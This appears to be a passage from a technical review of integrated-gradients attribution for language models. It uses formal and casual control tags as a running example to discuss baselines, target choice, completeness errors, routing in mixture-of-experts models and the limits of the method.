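F rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although setting x back to 0 would lower F from 1 to 0.

The softmax at the end of a language model has a similar effect. In the running example, let z be the model's score for "Please" minus its score for "Just". The probability of "Please" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at p = 0.8 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. Suppose the tag alone raised z from 0 to 6.9, and so raised p from 0.5 to 0.999. Multiplying the final slope by the change in z would credit the tag with 0.007, although p rose by 0.499.

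### The formula and completeness

Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline input x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here xᵢ is one number in one token's embedding, and α runs from 0 at the baseline input to 1 at the real one. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so x gets a credit of 1, the full change in F.

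Each of the hundreds or thousands of numbers in an embedding gets its own score. A token's score is the sum of these, and the tag's score is the sum over its tokens. Some researchers instead report the length of a token's score vector. If the only nonzero scores in the vector are +0.9 and −0.9, their sum is 0 but the length is 1.27. The length shows that the prediction is sensitive to the token, but not whether the token makes the word more or less likely. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which also reports lengths, found that scores from a zero baseline concentrate on the earliest positions, where a control tag sits.

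Signed sums also have a property that lengths lack, called completeness: the scores of all tokens add up to F(x) − F(x′). To see why, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), the output at a point on the path. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), on the left and the sum of all the scores on the right.

A program replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced steps:

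IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the true difference, but they used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation model. In the one-variable example, where the correct credit is 1, five steps give 0.8 and fifty give 0.96.

### The procedure for one tag and one word

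To score the tag in "FORMAL: Your parcel is at the depot." for the next word "Please", a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Choose the position and the target F. The position is the full stop, and F could be the log-probability of "Please".
2. Look up the embeddings of the ten input tokens, which together form x.
3. Build a baseline input x′ of the same length. One option keeps the start token and sets the other nine embeddings to zero.
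4. For each k from 1 to m, feed the model the mixture x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) in place of the token embeddings. Compute F, then run a backward pass to get its gradient with respect to every number in the mixture.
5. Average the m gradients and multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
6. Add up the results within each token. The sum for FORMAL plus the sum for the colon is the tag's score.
7. Run the model on x and on x′, and compare F(x) − F(x′) with the total of all ten scores. If they differ by more than a few percent, increase m.

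The baseline input in step 3 follows the translation experiment of Sundararajan and colleagues, who zeroed every embedding except those of the start and end markers. An all-zero embedding corresponds to no real word, but they recommend it because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding represents the least possible importance. They also advise choosing a baseline input whose output is near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself. A log-probability near zero would mean that the model was already nearly certain of "Please", so this advice suits probabilities better.

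Dividing the tag's score by the total gives its share of the prediction, which can be negative or exceed 100%. Suppose "Please" has a probability of 0.3 at the baseline input and 0.8 at the real one. The total is ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98 nats. If the tag's score is 1.20 and the message's is −0.22, the tag's share is 122%. In a chemistry model studied by Sundararajan and colleagues, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of a prediction and all other pairs −3%. Anyone reporting shares should therefore specify whether they divided by the signed total or by the sum of absolute scores.

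Completeness also requires F to be continuous, which is not guaranteed in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The routing can change abruptly along the path, and gradients miss any jump in the output. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compares recomputing the routing at every step with storing the routing from the real input and reusing it along the whole path. Reusing the stored routing removes the jumps caused by the router, but the scores then describe a model with fixed routing, so the check in step 7 should use the same fixed routing at x′.

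### Probability, log-probability or a difference

With CASUAL as the baseline input, the total to divide depends on the target:

| Target F | With FORMAL | With CASUAL | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Please" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Log-probability of "Please" | −0.22 | −1.61 | 1.39 |
| Log-probability of "Please" minus that of "Just" | 1.39 | −1.39 | 2.77 |

Probabilities are easy to read but hide changes in unlikely words. If a tag raises a word's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, the word becomes a hundred times as likely, but the total score is only about 0.001. With log-probability, the total is 4.6 nats. Log-probabilities also add up over the tokens of a text, as the tag effect does, and so do their integrated-gradients scores if the baseline input is the same for every token.

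The target can also change how the total is divided. The slope with respect to z is p(1 − p) for the probability, 1 − p for the log-probability, and always 1 for the difference. Log-probability therefore gives more weight to the part of the path where "Please" is still unlikely. If the tag raises z there and the message raises it only once "Please" is already likely, the tag gets a larger share with log-probability than with the difference.

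The difference between two words' log-probabilities measures only how likely one word is relative to the other. Suppose a tag raises both "Please" and "Just" from 0.2 to 0.4, at the expense of all other words. The log-probability of "Please" rises by 0.69 nats, but the difference stays at zero, so the attributions sum to zero. That total is correct for testing whether the tag favours formal over casual wording, but misleading for testing whether it affects "Please" at all.

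A difference in log-probabilities between two words is also the difference in their logits, the raw scores that enter the softmax. A single logit is a riskier target. If the tag added 2 to every logit, all probabilities would stay the same, but attribution on a single logit would credit the tag with a change of 2. *The Attribution Contract* uses the logit of the word the model generated, with a zero baseline.

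Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, use a difference between whole responses:

F(x) = log p(preferred response | x) − log p(dispreferred response | x)

For a control tag, the two responses could be formal and casual versions of the same message. The method uses a neutral baseline input, such as zero or masked embeddings, and adds up the signed scores within each token. It uses only five steps for text models. It then replaces the three highest-scoring tokens with the baseline, and separately the three lowest-scoring ones, and uses the resulting changes in the model's internal values at the last token to build vectors for steering the model later. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, removing the tokens with the most negative scores made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B favour the preferred response more strongly, and removing those with the most positive scores did the opposite.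 This is evidence that the largest scores have the correct signs. Five steps may be enough to pick three tokens, but measuring a tag's share requires more accuracy.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) studies how models recognise that someone is testing them. Singh and Chaudhary instructed Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium to label 300 prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment". They applied integrated gradients to the difference between the two labels' logits at the last position, with a zero baseline and 50 steps. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and 45% in Phi-3 Medium.

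Singh and Chaudhary also set the scores of their own instructions to zero, to study only the prompts. The remaining scores no longer add up to F(x) − F(x′), because the instructions' scores are left out. The same masking would be a mistake in a study of control tags, because the tag is part of the text around the message.

### When only the tag moves

Replacing FORMAL with CASUAL in the baseline input changes only one token. The colon and the eight other tokens are identical in x and x′, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for them and their attributions are zero. By completeness, FORMAL's attribution is all of F(x) − F(x′), or 1.39 nats if F is the log-probability of "Please". This difference is the tag effect, which two forward passes give exactly and integrated gradients would only approximate with fifty forward and backward passes.

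If several tokens in a tag change, their scores still add up to the tag effect. Replacing "FORMAL EMAIL:" with "CASUAL CHAT:" would divide the effect between the register and the medium, which could be useful. The total would still add no information beyond what a tag swap gives, so a match between the two would not be evidence that the method is faithful.

Comparing two runs can also show which words a control setting affects, without computing gradients. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) describes an interface with sliders for properties of a text. For each generated token, the interface compares the probability under all the settings with the probability when one setting is removed, and highlights the tokens that the setting made more or less likely. When a slider was changed, the highlights correctly predicted the direction in which a token's probability moved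 81.4% of the time, compared with 67.2% for neutral tokens.

Integrated gradients can divide credit between the tag and the message only if the baseline input changes both. With the zero baseline described above, F(x′) is the model's output with neither the tag nor the message as input. The tag's score is then part of the joint effect of the tag and message, and this score can be quite different from the effect of removing the tag alone.

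### Two toy functions

Let a stand for the tag and b for the message. Both are 0 at the baseline input and 1 at the real input. The path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with a = b = α at every point.

First, let F = ab, so the output is formal only if the tag and the message both call for it. The gradient with respect to a is b, which equals α on the path. Its average as α goes from 0 to 1 is 0.5, so the tag scores 0.5. The message also scores 0.5 by the same calculation, yet deleting either one lowers F from 1 to 0.

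Now let F = min(1, a + b), so that either input alone is enough to bring F to 1. This could describe a FORMAL tag in front of "Dear Ms Okafor". Along the path, a + b = 2α, so F rises until α = 0.5 and then stays at 1. The gradient with respect to a is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the tag again scores 0.5. This time, however, deleting either input alone leaves F at 1.

| | F = ab | F = min(1, a + b) |
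|---|---|---|
| Total change in F | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated-gradients score of the tag | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated-gradients score of the message | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from deleting only the tag | 1 | 0 |
| Loss from deleting only the message | 1 | 0 |
| Plain gradient with respect to the tag at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Both scores are exact, so more steps would not change them. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight path is the only one that always gives equal scores to inputs that are interchangeable in F and have equal values at both ends of the path. In both functions a and b are interchangeable and the total is 1, so each gets 0.5. The plain gradient happens to agree with deletion in both cases. It is zero in the second function because the tag is redundant, but it was also zero in the one-variable example, where the input was indispensable.

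A researcher can tell the two cases apart with four forward passes, one each with the tag and message, the message alone, the tag alone and neither:

F(1, 1) − F(0, 1) − F(1, 0) + F(0, 0)

This is 1 for F = ab, where the output requires both the tag and the message, and −1 for F = min(1, a + b), where either alone is enough. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address such interactions between inputs.

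Other methods of dividing credit can satisfy completeness and still disagree with integrated gradients. The Shapley method switches the inputs from baseline to real value one at a time and averages each input's effect over all orders. For both toy functions it also gives 0.5 and 0.5. But the two methods differ on an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, F = min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight path x₁ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients give it all the credit, which is 1. The Shapley method gives each input 0.5, because whichever input moves second produces the entire change. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". A tag's share therefore depends on the rule for dividing credit as well as on the model.

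### Dividing credit inside the model

Integrated-gradients scores for the input depend only on the function F, not on how the network computes it. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance and treat it as a requirement, because two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores. Attention mass lacks this property. Implementation invariance also means the scores cannot show the route from the tag to the prediction. If two models compute the same F, their scores are identical even if one reads the tag directly from the full stop and the other reads it through the word "Your".

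Applying the formula to a layer's residual streams gives some information about the route. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for diffusion models, which write by filling in masked tokens over several steps. The path goes from the layer's internal values with the prompt masked to its values with the prompt present, while the tokens generated so far stay the same. This gives a score for each number in each position's vector.

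A similar design would suit a control tag in a decoder-only model. The two ends of the path would be the residual streams after some layer under CASUAL and under FORMAL. The later layers compute the prediction from these streams, so the scores at all positions add up to the tag effect of 1.39 nats. At the input, the word FORMAL gets the full score. After the last layer, the full stop gets it, because the model predicts the next word from that position alone. Halfway through, the scores might be 0.40 at the tag, 0.60 at the words of the message and 0.39 at the full stop. The 0.60 would be evidence of the indirect route through the message, which attention from the full stop to the tag does not measure. As with the toy functions, a position's score is not the loss from removing the information stored there.

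In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) measure how much each token contributes to a single layer's output. Because that output is a vector at each position rather than a single number, they use the length of the change in the vector along the path as their target. They first score how much each token contributes to each attention head's output, then how much each head contributes to the vector that leaves the layer. Multiplying the two scores and summing over heads gives each token's share. As a check, they also apply integrated gradients to the whole layer at once and measure the distance between the two sets of shares.

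They tested the method on BERT-base with 1,700 sentences and 32 steps. When the whole-layer calculation used the receiving token's own vector as the baseline for every token, the best combination of baselines had an average distance of 0.214. Changing the baseline for the second stage, from heads to output, changed the distance by at most about 0.001, so the baseline for the attention stage mattered much more.

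LIG could estimate how much the control tag FORMAL contributes to the first layer's output vector at "Your". Unlike attention mass, this estimate accounts for value vectors and the feedforward network. But it measures the length of the change in the vector, not its direction, so tags with opposite effects can get the same estimate, as they can with attention mass. It also describes the tag's effect on the layer's output rather than on the next word.

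The next word is the target in Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, which divides a word's probability among layers. At one position, the method takes the residual stream after each chosen layer and passes it straight to the model's final step, skipping the layers in between. This gives the probability that the final step would assign to the word at that depth. The path runs from a baseline vector through the chosen layers in order, and each layer gets the credit for the stretch that ends at it. Because a whole vector moves along each stretch, completeness reduces the integral to a difference between two probabilities:

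credit of layer L = p(after layer L) − p(after the previous chosen layer)

Adding these differences cancels the intermediate probabilities and leaves the final probability minus the baseline probability. The default version needs no gradients. In one example, Llama-3.2-1B answered that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi. The word "capital" had gained 0.959 of its probability by layer 12, while the last piece of "Hanoi" gained 0.59 in layer 16, the final layer.

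A researcher could run IG-Lens under FORMAL and under CASUAL, then subtract each layer's CASUAL credit from its FORMAL credit. If both runs start from the embedding of the full stop, which is the same in each, the differences add up to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The differences would show at what depth the final step could read the tag's effect on "Please", which may be many layers after the heads read the tag. Nguyen acknowledges that a layer gets little or no credit if it stores the register in a form only later layers can use. Nguyen also proposes testing the method by removing layers and checking whether the ones it singles out matter most, but does not report results.

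### Studies of tags and of fine-tuning

No published study appears to report both attention mass and integrated gradients for a model fine-tuned on control tags, so the evidence on the two measures comes from separate studies.

The closest work on tags is *ByGPT5* (2022), which studies models that write poems to match style tokens in the input. Its measure splits each attention block's output into one vector per input token and scores each vector by its distance from the full output. In a picture of GPT-2's scores for the last syllable of a four-line stanza, the style tokens do not stand out, which the paper takes as a sign that GPT-2 does not handle them well. But the style tokens could also have influenced that syllable through the words already written, so swapping them would be a better test.

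Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023), in *Let the Models Respond*, used gradients to study fine-tuning, though without tags. They trained two chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B, to be less toxic, either by fine-tuning on reasoned replies to hateful remarks or by reinforcement learning. They scored each prompt token by the length of its gradient vector and scaled the scores to add up to 1. Fine-tuning spread the scores more evenly over the prompt, while reinforcement learning hardly changed them. Yet for RedPajama the rate of toxic completions fell by similar amounts, from 0.13 to 0.09 with fine-tuning and to 0.10 with reinforcement learning. A shift in the gradient scores is therefore a poor measure of how much training has changed a model's behaviour.

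## How far integrated gradients can be trusted on language models

Integrated gradients divide the difference between a model's outputs at two inputs, the actual input and a baseline, among the input tokens. If the output at the baseline is arbitrary, the difference is too, so a tag's score can mean little even when it is calculated exactly.

### Baseline inputs the model has never seen

The usual baseline input consists of zero embeddings, which a decoder-only model never receives in training. The model therefore doesn't learn to treat a zero embedding as an absent word, and its output on the baseline may differ from the prediction it would make without the tag.

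In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object to methods that replace a token with a zero vector, a random token or an arbitrary mask and record the change in output. They argue that the change reflects how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar input rather than the token's role. They also criticise gradient methods, because a gradient measures sensitivity to a tiny change, while people usually want to know what happens when a word is removed. Integrated gradients partly escape this second criticism, because by completeness their scores sum to a finite change, the difference between the output on the input, F(x), and the output on the baseline, F(x′). But the objection about unfamiliar input applies to them in full, since the baseline x′ is itself such a replacement. The points along the path from x′ to x are also mixtures that match no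 real token. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* cites two variants, Discretized and Sequential Integrated Gradients, in which a different path gives different scores.

Padding tokens, which programs add to make the texts in a batch equally long, are no safer as a baseline. Training normally hides them from the other tokens and leaves them out of the loss, so the model doesn't learn to treat them as missing words. Some models have no padding token. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) padded its inputs with the end-of-text token, which a language model has learned to treat as the end of a document.

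Madsen and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on inputs with missing tokens. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion model. During training, random tokens are replaced with a mask token and the model learns to restore them, so a mask comes to mean that nothing is known about that position. They score an input token by how much replacing it with a mask lowers the predicted word's logit. They call a score faithful if it predicts the effect of such a change within a stated tolerance and if training included changes of that kind. Masking meets the second condition. The mask would also give integrated gradients a sensible starting point, though the model would still not have been trained on the mixtures between the mask and the real word.

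A decoder-only model can learn something similar about its tags. Untagged training examples aren't enough, because an untagged input is two tokens shorter than a tagged one and the baseline must match the tagged input's length. A neutral tag of equal length works if some training examples included it, as in Higuchi and colleagues' experiments.

For the input "FORMAL: Your parcel is at the depot.", the main options are:

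| Baseline input | Seen in training? | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embeddings for tag and message | No | The effect of tag and message together, compared with a meaningless input |
| Neutral tag, same message | Only if training used the neutral tag | The effect of FORMAL compared with no stated register |
| CASUAL, same message | Both parts, but perhaps not together | The effect of FORMAL compared with CASUAL |
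| CASUAL, casual message of equal length | Inputs like it, yes | The effect of a formal input compared with a casual one |

Using the opposite tag as the baseline removes whatever FORMAL and CASUAL have in common, such as the information that a help-desk message follows, so it suits the identity claim. But if only the tag changes, its score is simply the tag effect. If the baseline instead pairs CASUAL with a casual message, integrated gradients divides the change in output between the tag and the message, and both ends of the path are like inputs the model has learned to handle. The tag's score is then its share of the whole shift from casual to formal, which can still differ from the effect of swapping the tag alone, as the toy functions showed.

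### Scores that don't come from fine-tuning

A tag can score highly because of its position, the length of its embedding or the model's architecture, so a high score doesn't show that fine-tuning taught the model to use the tag. Mamie and van den Bergh ran controls for this problem on a film recommender. They had fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict the rating, from 1 to 5, that a user would give a film from a written profile of the user's tastes and information about the film. They then scored the words in the profiles. They describe their method only as gradient attribution, and the model outputs a rating instead of text, so the results are only indirect evidence about integrated gradients and control tags.

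They repeated the analysis on the pretrained GPT-2 with an untrained rating layer, on the same architecture with random weights, and on the fine-tuned model using profiles whose words they had shuffled.

| Model and profiles | Average score of genre words, relative to other words | Rank correlation with the fine-tuned model | Shared words in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.546 | – | – |
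| Pretrained, untrained rating layer | 0.381 | 0.452 | 11 |
| Random weights | 1.169 | 0.229 | 11 |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled words | 1.121 | 0.807 | 10 |

The fine-tuned model's highest-scoring word was "widescreen", and its top 20 included "however" and "while" but no genre words. Eleven of these 20 were also in the top 20 for a model with random weights, which had learned nothing about films or English. Mamie and van den Bergh therefore do not interpret the scores as showing what the model learned from fine-tuning.

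The overlap of 11 words may be less striking than it looks. The scores' correlation with word frequency was −0.320 with a p-value of 0.027, which implies a list of about 48 words. If the top 20 came from that list, two random selections of 20 would share about eight words. The two models also ranked the words quite differently overall, with a correlation of 0.229.

Shuffling hardly changed the ranking (correlation 0.807). A model can learn which words matter without using their order, so this isn't evidence that the scores ignore training. The low scores for genre words also agree with the model's behaviour, because it had learned how generous each user was but little about which genres they liked. When Mamie and van den Bergh replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime thrillers, the predicted ratings rose by 0.070 on average, with no significant difference between romance,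 action and crime films.

For a control tag, the same controls would compare the fine-tuned model with the untuned model and one with random weights. Raw scores aren't comparable across models because gradients differ in size, so Mamie and van den Bergh used a ratio. For a tag, the ratio could be the average absolute score of the tag's tokens divided by that of the message's tokens. If it were 3.0 after fine-tuning and 2.8 with random weights, there would be little reason to attribute the tag's high score to fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on shuffled tags, used earlier to check swaps and attention, is the stricter control here too.

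### Influence that passes through the model's own words

Once a model has written part of a message, its own words become input for the next prediction and compete with the tag for credit. Suppose FORMAL usually leads the model to open with "Dear Ms Okafor" and CASUAL with "Hi Ada". The invented probabilities for a later "Please" are:

| Tag | Greeting already written | Probability of "Please" |
|---|---|---|
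| FORMAL | Dear Ms Okafor | 0.80 |
| CASUAL | Dear Ms Okafor | 0.76 |
| CASUAL | Hi Ada | 0.20 |

Swapping the tag while keeping the formal greeting changes the log-probability of "Please" by ln(0.80/0.76) = 0.05 nats. If the greeting changes with the tag, the difference is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 nats. A low score for the tag at "Please" would be correct for the prediction made after the formal greeting, but badly misleading as an explanation of why the message is formal.

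*The Attribution Contract* calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy and measures how much of the attribution score it could affect. The experiment applied integrated gradients, with a zero baseline, to answers of up to 16 tokens that the model OLMoE-1B-7B gave to 120 factual questions. On average, 29% of the total absolute score fell on words the model had already written, 25% on the question, 10% on the general instructions, and 36% on formatting tokens. Much of the formatting share went to the start token, which is also an attention sink.

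In a second run, the baseline input kept the model's own words at their real embeddings, so those words scored exactly zero and only the prompt could receive credit. The ranking of the prompt's tokens also changed: its rank correlation with the earlier ranking was 0.63, and the two shared 56% of their top five tokens on average. Holding the written words fixed prevents credit from going to them instead of the tag, but it doesn't recover the tag's influence on the choice of those words. In the example above, the tag would still score 0.05 nats at "Please".

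Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, measured how much each token Qwen3-4B predicted depended on the prompt and how much on the answer so far. They multiplied the activations of internal features by the gradient of the predicted token's logit, rather than using integrated gradients. The features came from transcoders, networks that approximate a model's feedforward networks using only a few active units at a time. Across five sampled answers to each of 40 prompts, the question received most of the attribution at first. The answer's earlier tokens received an equal share around the 25th token and about 55% by the 30th.

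Part of this decline occurs because the text that can receive attribution grows by one token at each step while the question stays the same length. In a related measurement that scored only the question, the total size of the question's scores at position 31 was still more than half its peak. A falling share therefore doesn't mean the prompt's direct influence has disappeared.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the features with the largest scores affect the answer. They took the ten question features with the largest scores, averaged over the whole answer, and strengthened or weakened each one according to the sign of its score. The average logit of the answer's tokens, relative to the vocabulary average, rose by 0.232 in one direction and fell by 0.093 in the other. Changing ten randomly chosen features had a less coherent effect.

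To include the tag's effect on a greeting, a researcher can use the log-probability of the whole message as the target. If "Dear Ms Okafor" has a probability of 0.9 under FORMAL and 0.1 under CASUAL, the greeting contributes ln 9 = 2.20 nats to the difference in log-probability between the two tags, while "Please" contributes only 0.05. This target still covers only one fixed message, so it doesn't measure how the later words would have changed after a casual greeting.

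### Checking the arithmetic

Averaging percentage errors can mislead when a researcher checks completeness for several predicted words. Suppose one word's total change is 2.00 nats with an error of 0.10, and another's is 0.01 with an error of 0.02. The percentage errors are 5% and 200%, which average 102.5%, although neither error is large in nats. *The Attribution Contract* instead divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the absolute changes, which gives 6% here.

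By this measure, integrated gradients did poorly on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. The median error over 60 questions was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding steps did not reliably help. Most of the error came from changes in routing along the path. Freezing the router, so that every step used the routing from the real input, lowered the median error to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. It reduced the error on all 60 questions with 50 steps and on 57 with 200. The same program was accurate to within 0.001% on a linear model, where the correct scores are known, so a programming mistake is unlikely to explain the errors.

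The frozen version still had an error of 17%. Some of this may be rounding, because the model ran in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. But architecture doesn't explain all of the error. Steerling-8B, which has no such router problem on the path, still had an error of 18% with 256 steps in its base version and 13% with 2,048 steps in its instruction-tuned version. The 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for most networks may be too few for some language models.

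The ranking of tokens can still be useful when the completeness error is large. *The Attribution Contract* removed OLMoE's input tokens in order of their scores and compared the damage to the prediction with the damage from removing them in random orders. The score order beat the random orders for 91% of predicted words, and for 78% in the reverse test, which revealed tokens in order of their scores. The completeness error was only weakly related to this advantage, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22.

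A researcher who reports a tag's share of the total needs a more accurate calculation than one who only wants to know which tokens matter most. If the total is 0.98 nats and the calculation misses 17% of it, the missing 0.17 nats could be as large as the tag's own score. Individual scores can also be wrong when the total is right. For example, if the tag's score is 0.3 nats too high and the message's is 0.3 too low, the errors cancel. The researcher should therefore also check that the tag's own score stays nearly the same when the number of steps doubles.

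Opposite signs can hide an effect even when every score is accurate:

- FORMAL might score +0.9 and its colon −0.8, giving the tag a total of only 0.1.
- A tag might score +0.5 on half of the test messages and −0.5 on the rest, for an average of zero.
- The output might rise along the first half of the path and fall back along the second, leaving a score of zero for a tag to which the model is very sensitive.

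Reporting positive and negative scores separately reveals cancellation between tokens and between messages, but cancellation along the path is visible only in the gradients at individual steps.

The choice of target also changed the rankings. On OLMoE, the correlation was 0.57 between rankings for a word's logit and its log-probability, and 0.47 between rankings for its log-probability and its probability. The numerical error on this model may explain part of the disagreement.

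### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Computing integrated gradients more accurately does not help with every question. According to the summary in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that completeness and linearity together don't make a method reliable for predicting how a model's output would change if the input changed slightly. On that question, every such method may do no better than chance. Integrated gradients have both properties.

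Linearity here concerns functions that are sums of separate parts, such as F(a, b) = f(a) + g(b). It requires that a's score for F equal its score for f alone. Completeness then fixes that score. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, it must be f(1) − f(0), whatever f does elsewhere. Compare two possibilities:

- If f(a) = a, the score is 1 and the slope at a = 1 is 1.
- If f(a) = 3a − 2a², the score is also 1, but the slope at a = 1 is −1.

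Slightly increasing *a* raises the output of one function and lowers the output of the other, and the score can't be used to tell which function the model is. This argument assumes that the model could be either one. If other evidence rules out one of them, the score may become informative again.

A slightly different embedding rarely corresponds to a real tag, but the same reasoning applies to replacing one tag with another. Suppose the log-probability of "Please" is −1.20 with a zero embedding in place of the tag and −0.22 with FORMAL, and that the message contributes nothing. The tag then scores 0.98. With CASUAL, the log-probability might be −1.61, in which case swapping the tags changes it by 1.39 nats, or it might be −0.22, in which case swapping has no effect. The score from a zero baseline is the same in both cases, so it cannot establish the identity claim, however many integration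 steps are used.

The theorem shows that completeness and linearity alone cannot guarantee an answer, so the researcher needs to test the particular question directly. The scores can still be informative about the two inputs they compare, such as the same message under FORMAL and under CASUAL. The theorem also does not show that the scores usually mislead on trained models, which are not arbitrary functions. *The Attribution Contract* gives two examples of tasks that the result covers: finding inputs a model relies on for the wrong reasons, and telling a person what to change to get a different outcome. Choosing another tag to make a message casual is an example of the second task, and the researcher can settle that question by trying the tag.

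*The Attribution Contract* also notes that the theorem does not cover integrated gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, because they are not complete there. This is not a reason to use them, since a method that breaks the theorem's assumptions can still fail.

### Results on a benchmark of internal components

Arora and colleagues used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to test how well integrated gradients identify the parts of a model that matter. The benchmark has 12 combinations of model and task, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B and tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. In this test, the methods rank attention heads, feedforward networks and the input as a whole, so the results do not directly show how reliable the score of a single input token is.

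Each prompt in the benchmark has a counterfactual partner that calls for a different answer, and this partner serves as the baseline input. To evaluate a ranking, a program leaves the highest-ranked components alone and gives all the others their values from the partner's run. It then measures how much of the correct answer's lead remains. The main score is the area under the resulting curve, as the share of components left alone grows from 0.1% to 100%. It can exceed 1, because a partly replaced model may favour the correct answer more strongly than the intact one. A second score, compactness, counts how often the correct answer stays ahead and gives more weight to small sets of components. The averages on the validation data were:

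| Method | Main score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0.25 | – |
| Gradient at the real input only | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Averaging gradients along the path clearly improved on using a single gradient. Five steps were too few, but ten were enough. On a task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to, the score for Qwen2.5-0.5B rose from 0.25, no better than random, to 1.37. Ranking components evidently takes far fewer steps than some models need for the scores to add up.

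Matryoshka Attribution, Arora and colleagues' own method, learns its ranking of components. At each training step it picks a random number of components to keep, partly replaces the rest, and adjusts the scores to preserve the correct answer. They prove that a single step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients with different weights along the path and the mean subtracted. When they switched off the learning, the main score dropped from 2.06 to 1.33, almost the same as for integrated gradients. The improvement therefore comes from repeatedly updating the scores while other components are partly replaced, which probably lets the method account for interactions that integrated gradients miss.

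Integrated gradients nearly matched the learned method on compactness, which measures how well a method finds a small set of components that keeps the correct answer ahead. This is good evidence that they rank components well when the baseline is a realistic counterfactual. It is weaker evidence for the size of any one score, because the benchmark uses only the order of the components and averages over many prompts. A comparable test for a control tag would start from a casual message under CASUAL, restore the tokens of the formal input in order of their scores, and record how much of the lead of "Please" over "Just" returns when the tag is restored.
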